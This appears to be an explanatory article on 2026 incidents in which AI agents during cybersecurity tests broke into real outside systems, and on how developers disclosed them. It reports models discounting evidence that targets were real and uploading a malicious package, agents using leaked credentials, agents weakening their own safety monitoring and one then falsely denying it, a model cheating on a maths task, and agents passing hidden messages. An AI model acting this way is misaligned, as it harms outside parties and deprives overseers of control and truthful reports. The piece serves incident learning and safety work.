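Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a simpler failure than OpenAI's. The test instructions said that everything was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, so they did not have to escape containment.

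The models' own judgement remained as a possible layer of defence. The models had evidence that the systems were real but discounted it and carried on. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

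A single misconfiguration weakened both layers. It opened the network and made the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to ignore signs that something was wrong. An engineer could catch this before a test by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Engineers could also instruct the model to stop and report if a system seems real, although a model trying to complete its task may still find a reason to dismiss the evidence.

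Unclear instructions can cause trouble even when agents are deliberately given internet access. In AISI's incident, the agents had open access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Poor engineering at one company does not fully explain similar failures at four developers and a government institute. All five were testing models that had recently become good at hacking, in environments built for weaker models.

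### Incident reports as a safeguard

An incident report can be a safeguard because it lets others fix a weakness before it harms them. JFrog could fix its software because OpenAI reported the flaws. Any developer that reads the July timeline can check whether its own sandboxes share a service, its monitors cover internal tests, and its staff know when to stop a run.

Reporting also helped to solve the July case, because each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its records.

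OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government. In June, an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal, but OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. Until then, the portal's owners had no reason to look for the weakness, and anyone else could have exploited it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

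OpenAI may not have known about the breach for all of that time, since it found many cases by searching old records after July. But it withheld at least one case it knew about. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that a model had turned a public wiki into a message board for agents, and that OpenAI kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The company has since begun work on rules for disclosing such incidents.

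Early statements can also understate a problem. On 28 July, OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. Kahn writes that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents of unauthorised activity. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Outsiders learned of most of these about four months late, after OpenAI had trained newer models.

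The published cases are still useful, partly because they differ so much. One model publicly posted a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. On 20 October, OpenAI said that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Other developers can test for such behaviour before it occurs in their own systems.

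Disclosing incidents has drawbacks for a company. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation, and METR worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. A developer that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that does not look. Counts of published incidents are therefore a poor way to compare companies, and a rule that penalised high counts would favour developers that do not look.

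Legal deadlines would make delays harder to justify. New York's 72-hour limit will be far shorter than the three months Australia waited, but it covers only critical safety incidents, and a breach with minor direct effects might not qualify. Developers most need early warning of these smaller cases. If the late-May observation had reached everyone responsible for containment, OpenAI would have had six weeks to act before the break-in.

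The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by the large AI companies did things their users had not wanted, got out of a test or made up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. METR's own investigation of the July attack had to leave out the earlier incidents in training, where the agents had first learned to leave each other messages.
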